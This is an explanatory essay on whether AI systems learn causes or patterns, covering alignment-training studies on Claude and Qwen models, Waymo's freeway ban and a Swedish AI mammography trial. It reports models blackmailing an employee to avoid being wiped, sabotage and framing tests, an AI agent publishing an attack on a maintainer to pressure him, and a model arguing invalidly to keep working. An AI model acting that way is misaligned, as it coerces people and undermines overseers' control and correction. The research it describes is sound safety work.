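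However, a lack of understanding alone doesn't fully explain the case. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than older, less capable Claude models, although one would expect a more capable model to reason better. Its errors also all favoured continuing the task, whereas ignorance would presumably produce some errors in the other direction. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real, and people easily overlook a bad argument for a true conclusion.

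The defender could go further and say that a system doesn't really understand that an action is harmful unless it refrains from it. This makes the fourth step true by definition but moves the difficulty to the third. If understanding includes acting well, a correct explanation no longer shows that a system understands, and people have to observe how it acts to find out. They would then be trusting its behaviour, which they could have done without mentioning understanding.

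The reply therefore changes the premise more than it defends it. A more accurate fourth step would be that a system acts on a correct judgement if it makes that judgement while acting, and if acting on it serves what training has led the system to pursue. Explanations given on request are weak evidence that either condition holds.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with a score that rises when beds become free. The model may explain perfectly why asthma is dangerous, but a hospital can look for better evidence by testing it when the score conflicts with a patient's safety. The hospital could give the model a full day's work in a simulated ward that it has no reason to recognise as a test, include a patient with asthma whose admission would lower the score, and see whether the model admits her.

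## Whether teaching a system reasons improves its behaviour in new situations

A hospital can only test the model it is given, but the developer can try to change how the model acts. One proposal is to show the model examples of good behaviour and also teach it why some actions are better than others. Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, but they hope that a model that has learned the reasons will work out what to do in new ones. Teachers have similar hopes for their pupils, and psychologists have tested whether explaining helps people handle new situations.

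### Robots, vehicles and exceptions

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, asked 150 people to learn about two kinds of alien robot, glorps and drents. Everyone saw the same eight robots, each labelled as a glorp or a drent. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, a pattern that was easy to notice but did not fit two of the robots. A subtler rule fit all eight. Glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat feet, although no two robots had feet of the same shape.

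In one experiment, people studied two kinds of robot, called glorps and drents. Half had to explain why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half had to describe each robot. Both groups spent 50 seconds on each robot, then sorted new ones, some with unfamiliar feet. The explainers were over four times as likely to find the rule about feet. The describers had mentioned feet more often, but they had missed what the different foot shapes had in common.

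Describing the robots might have stopped people from finding a rule they would otherwise have found, so Williams and Lombrozo ran two more experiments with different comparison groups. They told everyone beforehand that they would have to sort new robots.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who found the rule | Others who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
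| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied as they liked | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Williams and Lombrozo think this happens because a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern. Someone who has to explain why a round robot is a glorp can't appeal to its body shape, so she looks for another reason. A later experiment, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, suggests that explaining makes people more likely to think of the right rule in the first place. Still, most explainers missed the rule in each of the three robot experiments. In the first, the describers were better than the explainers at recognising most of the robots they had studied.

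Looking for a pattern that covers every case can be a mistake when there isn't one. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), 240 people sorted ten vehicles into two made-up categories, some while explaining and others while thinking aloud, and got feedback after each guess. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorising the colours. Each also had a feature that suited it to a hot or a cold climate. For half the people, climate always predicted the category, and explaining made no clear difference to how fast they learned. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern, and 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud.

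In a second experiment, people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. When the patterns had exceptions, people who explained as they studied made more mistakes about the exceptions than people who expected to explain later. The difference remained after four rounds of correction.

Explaining seems to push people towards broad rules. That should help in a new case the rule covers, but it may do harm in an exception, such as a patient who reacts badly to a drug that helps almost everyone.

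### Teaching Claude why

In the experiments on language models, unlike those on people, the learner is given reasons that somebody else has written, and these mostly explain why an action is right or wrong. A model could learn them without learning any more about cause and effect in medicine. But in both kinds of experiment, the hoped-for benefit is good judgement in cases that training did not cover.

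*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from doing harm to protect themselves or their goals. In one test, a model handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to reveal the affair. In two other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The *misalignment rate* is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

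These scenarios are invented, but Anthropic (2026) describes a similar real case. After the maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models failed the tests because nearly all their safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar role, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

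To find out what would help, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured the size of each set in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, which are mostly words or parts of words.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals to do harm, in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
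| Refusals that also reason about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals that reason about values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain refusals came from about 10,000 transcripts in which a model had an opportunity to do harm, much like those in the tests, and did not take it. Training Sonnet 4 on them had little effect. For the next set, the researchers gave the model that wrote the responses an extra instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They then deleted the instruction and trained Sonnet 4 on the responses alone. The model in these transcripts still refused to do harm, but it said more about the values at stake.

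The advice set looks much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to talk about it. In one example, a security expert at an electricity company wants automated defences to act on more of the power grid without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff. The assistant declines to name a limit, but asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests allowing immediate automatic action only for steps that are easy to reverse. This conversation is very different from reading Kyle's email, yet 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests.

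The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. As with the table of falls, a good score under familiar conditions was weak evidence of good performance under unfamiliar ones.

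Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching reasons earlier, before a model learns to hold conversations. They trained models on documents discussing Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have, and on stories about AI characters who behave well and whose thoughts the narrator describes. Although none of this material was written to resemble the tests, training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because it covers only the blackmail test and a model with much less safety training.

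### One set of examples, two lessons

If reasons matter, models that learn different reasons for the same behaviour should act differently in new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this using preferences about cheese. They wrote two documents explaining why a model might prefer cream cheese to Brie and make similar choices. One explanation was that the model valued things people can afford, and the other was that it valued American culture. They trained one copy of a small language model on texts discussing the first document and another on texts discussing the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

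The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, much as every training level of CoinRun was consistent with both reaching the coin and running to the right. The explanation each copy had read beforehand appears to have determined which value it learned from the conversations.

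Li and colleagues then tested models in a scenario where the model handles email at a company and finds out that it may be replaced. They wrote a specification that describes how the model should behave and why. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no threat of replacement.

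| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples of good behaviour with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then the same examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are misalignment rates for two openly available models. The documents helped most when there were few examples. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without them, so enough examples with reasoning could replace the documents on this test.

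The order of training may matter too. Li and colleagues normally train a model on the documents before it learns that it is an assistant with a name. A reader discussing *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong worried that a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. This worry applies to the email tests, the more realistic of the two experiments, because they used models that had already learned to be assistants.

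Li and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of reasons by comparing three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

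The amount of text can't explain this difference, because the two longer specifications were the same length and the training sets were the same size. But the extra rules also helped, so some of the benefit of a fuller specification comes from detail of any kind.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, but in their data the benefit of the advice set depended largely on a rewriting step. To produce the set, a model drafted each response under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then a model reread the draft beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%, only slightly below the 22% of a model with no extra training.

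The unrevised drafts also gave advice about dilemmas, presumably with reasons, so giving some reasons was not enough. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have made the advice clearer, more cautious or more consistent, and any of these changes could have caused the improvement. The same doubt applies to the refusals that included reasoning about values, because the extra instruction that produced the reasoning also called for openness and deference to humans.

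Variety helps even when it teaches no reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model could use, and made the background instructions more varied. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. The model improved slightly but significantly faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Perhaps it had learned that its standards still apply when tools are available. The advice set may have worked partly because it covered many different situations.

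Another possibility is that documents about AI behaviour simply make the subject more prominent in a model's later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment that supports this. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. Both sets included the systems' reasons for rejecting the alternative. They then trained all the copies further on mathematics, programming and other reasoning.

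On most tests in conversation, the copy that had read about good choices and the copy that had read about bad ones behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a copy that had read neither set. On tests where the model acted with tools, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. If reading about bad choices improves a model as much as reading about good ones, the reasons in the documents can't be what helped. However, the documents about good choices produced better behaviour on a blackmail test. The experiment used fictional scenarios, whereas Li and colleagues used documents explaining a specification. It also left out safety training, which might have increased the documents' effect.

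The cheese experiment has a simpler rival explanation. Documents that praise affordability might make a model prefer cheap things by themselves, without changing what it learns from the conversations about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated the effect of the combination:

extra effect = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

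Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose the model prefers the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither kind of training, and 50% of the time with either one alone. If the two effects simply add up, it will prefer the cheaper item 60% of the time with both, and the extra effect is zero. Only a figure above 60% would show that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, giving 12 cases. The extra effect was clearly positive in six cases, barely positive in one and uncertain in the other five. The largest was about 20 percentage points.

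The more realistic result held up better when Baines and colleagues retested it. The models that Li and colleagues had released again had low misalignment rates, 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B. But when Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves and made 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradict the specification, its rate rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%, so the documents still gave some protection. With 20% contradictory examples, the rate was 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

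Baines and colleagues also invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

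A further experiment tested whether the documents could teach a rule without examples of it in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This is some evidence against the idea that a model will work out the right behaviour from a principle alone. It is weaker evidence about whether teaching reasons helps, because the documents presented following the charter as the clerk's ultimate aim and did less to explain why its rules were good.

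Teaching a system explicit reasons may not be necessary to improve its behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and its behaviour also improved in areas the training had not covered.

Anthropic developed the training methods as well as the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests and the broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the tests. If Mythos 5 is one of those models, the methods did not prevent its attack on a stranger's software project.

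### Separating reasons from quality and variety

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the reasons. A developer would collect a set of situations and write three responses to each. All three would reach the same decision, be the same length and go through the same amount of rewriting.

| Version | What the response contains besides the decision |
|---|---|
| Own reason | The reason that applies to this situation |
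| Swapped reason | An equally well-written reason from a different situation |
| No reason | Equally careful practical detail |

If the model trained on each situation's own reason behaves best in new situations, the content of the reasons matters. If a model trained on reasons swapped between situations does just as well, the benefit comes from something else, such as a thoughtful style. Repeating the experiment with a narrow and a wide range of situations would show how much variety helps.

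*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller version of this, in which researchers swapped the explanations in a prompt's worked examples. Accuracy fell noticeably on several sets of problems but remained fairly high. This suggests that the content of explanations matters somewhat, although the models may have done fairly well because they could solve many of the problems without any explanation. The experiment did not involve training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from swapped reasons.

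A test of whether a model has learned a reason should include cases where the reason no longer applies, since the model should then change its decision. In the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, the right decision is always to hold back, so a model that had only become more cautious would score perfectly. Suppose a model has learned not to disable a rival system because that would undermine the people in charge. If those people ask it to disable the system in a planned safety drill, it should agree. Including such cases would test counterfactual understanding through the model's behaviour. It would also catch the fault that Williams and colleagues found in people, who applied a rule even to its exceptions.

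A hospital version of the experiment could use the pneumonia records. Every training response would advise admitting patients with asthma. In one training set, the responses would explain that such patients had died less often because they received intensive care. In another, they would give a reason taken from a different disease. The researchers would then describe two new groups with low death rates: patients treated early because they had a history of chest pain, and young patients who had received no special care. A model that had learned from the explanation should admit the patients with chest pain and send the young ones home, while a model that had only learned to discount low death rates would admit both groups.

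## When to delegate high-stakes decisions

A hospital that buys an AI system rarely knows whether the system has learned why things happen or only what usually happens, but the hospital still has to decide how much to let the system do. Philosophers disagree about whether a good *track record* (measured performance over many past cases of the same kind) is enough to base that decision on.

### Trusting a record

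In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in believing a system's results even if nobody can follow how it reaches them. In their example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, meaning that it gives the right dose most of the time, a doctor has good reason to believe its next answer. They require more evidence of reliability than a high score on one test. This evidence can come from tests against known results, checks on whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts.

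*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses the argument that people who insist on explanations of AI are holding it to a standard that medicine doesn't meet, since doctors already rely on many treatments they can't explain. In the argument's two examples, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Some treatments with a convincing explanation have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

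Buijsman objects that aspirin is a treatment, while a diagnostic system makes or helps make decisions, and doctors can give reasons for their decisions. A doctor might say that she prescribes lithium because it has helped similar patients in trials. But that reason is a track record and doesn't explain how lithium works. The objection therefore shows that doctors can justify their choices, but it doesn't show that they understand causes.

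A more important difference between aspirin and most AI systems is that a trial of aspirin records what happens when doctors give people the drug, whereas a diagnostic system's accuracy on past patients only shows how well it predicts. Accurate predictions can still be dangerous to act on, as with the asthma rule. So the comparison with aspirin supports relying on a system after a trial of the decisions people will make with it, but not relying on every system that predicts accurately.

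A good record can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is unclear, the system rightly favours a serious diagnosis for anyone with that postcode. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the system will start to recommend unnecessary operations. The mistake will be hard to notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient whose life the surgeon saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would reveal it. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change as they take in new data.

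Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer in *Response to our reviewers* that trust comes in degrees and that people can add other indicators of reliability to their list. They also expect doctors to check whether an output is reasonable. Such a check would catch an absurd dose of chemotherapy, but "serious cancer" is a reasonable diagnosis for someone from that neighbourhood. To question it, the doctor would need to know both that the factory had closed and that the system relied on postcodes.

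Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. If a system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both groups believe the prediction and both are trying to be safe. A hospital that let the system order the drugs would have to make this choice for every baby in advance.

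### Knowing that an answer is right

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) sets a higher standard, under which an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she doesn't know the time, because the clock would have misled her a minute later.

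Many philosophers say that knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning the belief could not easily have been wrong. For an algorithm, this means its answer must also be right in similar situations where it would give the same answer. Vandenburgh applies this to a program that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took the X-rays of people with and without Covid from different collections, and the program learned partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Researchers then tested it by pairing healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's X-ray. The program did worse on these pictures, so some of its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong.

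Whether an answer is safe also depends on where people use the system. Imagine a Covid detector that also flags everyone with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital with 98 Covid patients and 2 SARS patients, 2% of its positive results are wrong, but in a hospital with 60 and 40, 40% are wrong. Vandenburgh would say that doctors in the second hospital don't know that a patient has Covid even when the detector is right, because the patient could easily have had SARS. The detector only has to handle the changes that people can expect where they use it.

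The two positions are therefore closer than they look, since someone who goes by track records would also reject the detector after measuring its performance in the second hospital. They disagree about systems that are right for an irrelevant reason in a place where that reason keeps working. For example, a program might tell gulls from warblers by checking for water in the picture, and it would be accurate as long as the birds stayed in their usual habitats. Someone who cares only about accuracy can accept this program, but Vandenburgh doesn't.

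Vandenburgh defines trust narrowly, as treating an output as sufficient for belief, and argues that people need knowledge before they act on an output without seeking more evidence. This standard would be too strict as a rule for every output. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps 60% of patients doesn't know that it will help the next one, and she is still right to prescribe it. If she weighs an AI's output against other evidence, she isn't trusting it in Vandenburgh's sense. The standard is therefore most relevant to systems whose answers nobody checks.

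### A screening trial in Sweden

Radiologists kept checking scans in the largest success so far for trusting AI based on its track record. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI, while in the other group a program decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

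| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The bottom row matters because finding more cancers at screening helps most if fewer dangerous ones appear later. The rate of these later cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain this, since the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do.

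The trial compared the results of two ways of running a screening service, which is the choice a health service faces. Routine scans are also the kind of case where past performance should be a good guide. The trial is therefore strong evidence for using this program in this way in similar places, whether or not the program understands cancer.

The trial is much weaker evidence for letting the program read scans alone, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan. It also can't show whether the program relies on something like the space above a patient's shoulders. If the program relied on a feature of the scanners, it might send the wrong women's scans to a single reader at a hospital with different scanners. That radiologist might still catch any cancers, but the women would have lost their second reader without anyone noticing.

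### Driverless cars on the freeway

A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to correct it. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over the full distance instead of 1,020.

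Outside researchers also found a large difference. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that a study by an institute funded by American insurers found 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), to make the comparison the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes.

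On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It still carries passengers on city streets.

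Waymo's cars had made the same mistake in the spring. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* describes cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into work zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents before Waymo recalled 4,000 cars. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars made the mistake again.

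The record and the ban are about different things, so they don't conflict. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. It also says that the cities it serves get no appreciable snow, and that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths. The comparison counts only crashes, so it misses serious mistakes such as driving through a closed work zone without hitting anybody.

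The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool versions, and that recent miles make up a growing share.

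So the 82% figure can't show whether California was right. A regulator that went only by crashes would have had to wait until a car hit someone. On the other hand, some people who would have taken a Waymo will now drive themselves, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than those drivers on freeways too, though there aren't enough freeway miles to tell.

### How rare novel cases have to be

The choice between an AI with a good record and one with real understanding depends partly on how often novel situations arise. In these invented error rates, a pattern matcher does slightly better than an AI with real understanding in familiar cases and much worse in novel ones.

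| | Errors in familiar cases | Errors in novel cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 1% | 40% |
| System with counterfactual understanding | 2% | 10% |

If p is the share of cases that are novel, the two systems make equally many errors when

0.01(1 − p) + 0.40p = 0.02(1 − p) + 0.10p

which gives p = 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%. The system that understands is better if novel cases are more common than that, and the pattern matcher is better if they are rarer.

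Errors in novel cases may also do more harm, because people have no routine for catching them. If each one does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.33%, or one novel case in 300. In 10,000 cases, 100 of them novel, the pattern matcher makes 139 errors and the other system makes 208. If each novel error counts as ten, the totals become 499 for the pattern matcher and 298 for the other system, so the other system does less harm.

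The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers that go into it are hard to find because the test cases have to resemble the novel cases still to come. Twenty such cases would usually be enough to tell these two systems apart, since the pattern matcher would get about 8 wrong and the other system about 2. But once a hospital has treated many Covid patients, developers can train on their records, and Covid stops being novel. And developers can't learn much about how a car will handle a flood from how it handled construction closures.

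Novel cases also tend to arrive together. Suppose a hospital sees none for nine years, and in the tenth year a pandemic makes 40% of its cases novel. Over the whole decade, 4% of cases are novel, so the system that understands has a lower error rate (2.3% against 2.6%). But anyone who compared the two systems after nine years would have found that it made twice as many errors as the other, and would probably have stopped using it.

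The 10% error rate is also an assumption. In real data, causal knowledge has helped mainly when a change was severe. A system that judges correctly may also still act badly. If the system that understands got 30% of novel cases wrong, it would be the better choice only where more than 9% of cases were novel.

### Handing over unfamiliar cases

A system that doesn't understand a novel case can still avoid a mistake if it recognises this and asks for help. Waymo's cars can contact a person for more information in some difficult or unusual situations, and the company says this is one reason it has been able to expand safely.

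How well this works depends on how often a system detects that it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks language models factual questions and measures how often, among those a model fails to answer correctly, it guessed instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

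Suppose the invented pattern matcher guesses at one of these rates in the novel cases it would get wrong, and hands the rest of those cases to a doctor, who gets 10% of them wrong. At a rate of 50%, it makes 20 of its usual 40 errors in every 100 novel cases and hands over the other 20, of which the doctor gets 2 wrong. The total falls from 40 errors to 22.

| How often it guesses | Errors per 100 novel cases | Share of novel cases above which the system with understanding is better |
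|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 | 3.2% |
| 59% | 25 | 6.2% |
| 50% | 22 | 7.7% |
| 11% | 8 | None |
| 4% | 5 | None |

In the last two rows, the pattern matcher makes fewer errors than the other system in both familiar and novel cases. Detecting its own limits makes up for its lack of understanding, at least when the other system never hands off cases.

Handing over is harder than these figures make it look. A model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate may partly reflect too much caution. Noticing that you don't know a fact is also different from noticing that an ordinary-looking case isn't ordinary. The pneumonia patients with asthma, for example, would have looked routine to the models.

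False alarms are another problem. Suppose 1 case in 100 is novel, and a system flags 80% of novel cases and 5% of familiar ones for doctors to review. Out of every 10,000 cases, the doctors would see 80 novel and 495 familiar ones. Because about six in seven of these are routine, the doctors may begin to approve the system's suggestions without looking closely. Véliz and colleagues call people's tendency to overestimate such systems *automation complacency*, and they think it could be especially dangerous in medicine.

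To hand over a decision safely, a system has to detect the problem and then do something safe until help arrives. Waymo's cars have failed at both steps. The cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closure signs, so nothing triggered a request for help. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an empty car that detected a flooded stretch of road it might not be able to cross, but drove on at a lower speed. Waiting safely is easy with a breast scan, which can be held for a second reader, but much harder at freeway speed.

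### Human experts also match patterns

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person will handle it better than the AI. Much of what looks like expert insight is itself pattern matching. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the work contains regular cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice and feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers generally don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable.

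These conditions amount to a good track record in a stable setting, which is also what Durán and Jongsma ask of an algorithm. They give no special reason to trust a firefighter's intuition about a kind of fire nobody has fought before. If the doctor in the last example misjudged 30% of the cases she received instead of 10%, the system that guesses half the time would end up with 26 errors per 100 novel cases instead of 22. A hospital should therefore measure how well its doctors handle unfamiliar cases before it relies on them as a safeguard.

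People have some advantages over machines. A doctor can phone a colleague, ask the patient another question or order a new test, and she may have read about the new disease that morning. Some of this is counterfactual understanding, but much of it is access to more information, which developers could also give to a machine.

Human mistakes are also less uniform. If one driver misses a sign, the next may still see it. But the three cars that entered one closure on the same day suggest that cars running the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry very different risks if one of them tends to make many errors at once.

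### What the law asks of the people in charge

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many medical devices that use AI. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

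The Act relies on a person to notice when the system has gone wrong, and doesn't require the system to understand anything. That is reasonable for a radiologist with a scan on the screen and time to think. It would do little for a doctor who receives 575 flagged cases, or for a patient whose diagnosis looks normal to an overseer who hasn't been told about the factory.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules for driverless cars that include standards for the staff who help cars remotely, stricter checks before the state grants a permit, and wider reporting of data. The rules also keep driverless cars out of designated areas during a public safety incident, and any car already inside has to leave. A car ordered to stay out or leave doesn't have to recognise the emergency itself, but this works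 only for emergencies that somebody has already noticed and reported.

### Evidence for each degree of delegation

How much evidence a system needs depends on who is in a position to catch its mistakes.

| What the system does | Who can catch a mistake | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | A person who checks every case | Accuracy on recent local cases, and a check that people still reject bad advice |
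| Decides how much attention a case gets | A person who sees every case, but sometimes only briefly or alone | A trial that compares outcomes with usual practice |
| Decides familiar cases and hands over the rest | A person, if the system asks | A trial, tests of how often it recognises cases that testers have altered, and proof that someone can take over in time |
| Decides every case | Nobody, until afterwards | All of the above, tests under many changed conditions that nobody announces to it, and observation of what it does when its reward conflicts with safety |

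The Swedish program falls in the second row and has the evidence required there. Waymo's cars roughly fit the third row. Their record on city streets is excellent, but the cars that drove past the closure signs did badly on what separates the third row from the second.

Understanding matters most in the last row. Testers can't try every change, so they need some reason to expect good decisions in untested conditions. The best available reason is evidence that the system represents what depends on what and uses that when it acts. Researchers can look for this evidence by changing one condition at a time and, where their methods allow, examining the system's internal activity. For a system that only gives advice, the same research would be useful but less urgent, because a good trial can show directly whether the advice helps.

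All the evidence in the table has to be current. A software update or a factory closure can make last year's trial a poor guide, so a hospital needs to repeat at least some of its tests and know in advance which results would make it take a decision back from the system.

According to Sataua, California will keep the freeway restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Another hundred million miles on city streets wouldn't show that. Tests with staged closures and parked police cars could cover the first two, but other hazards are much harder to test because someone has to think of them first.
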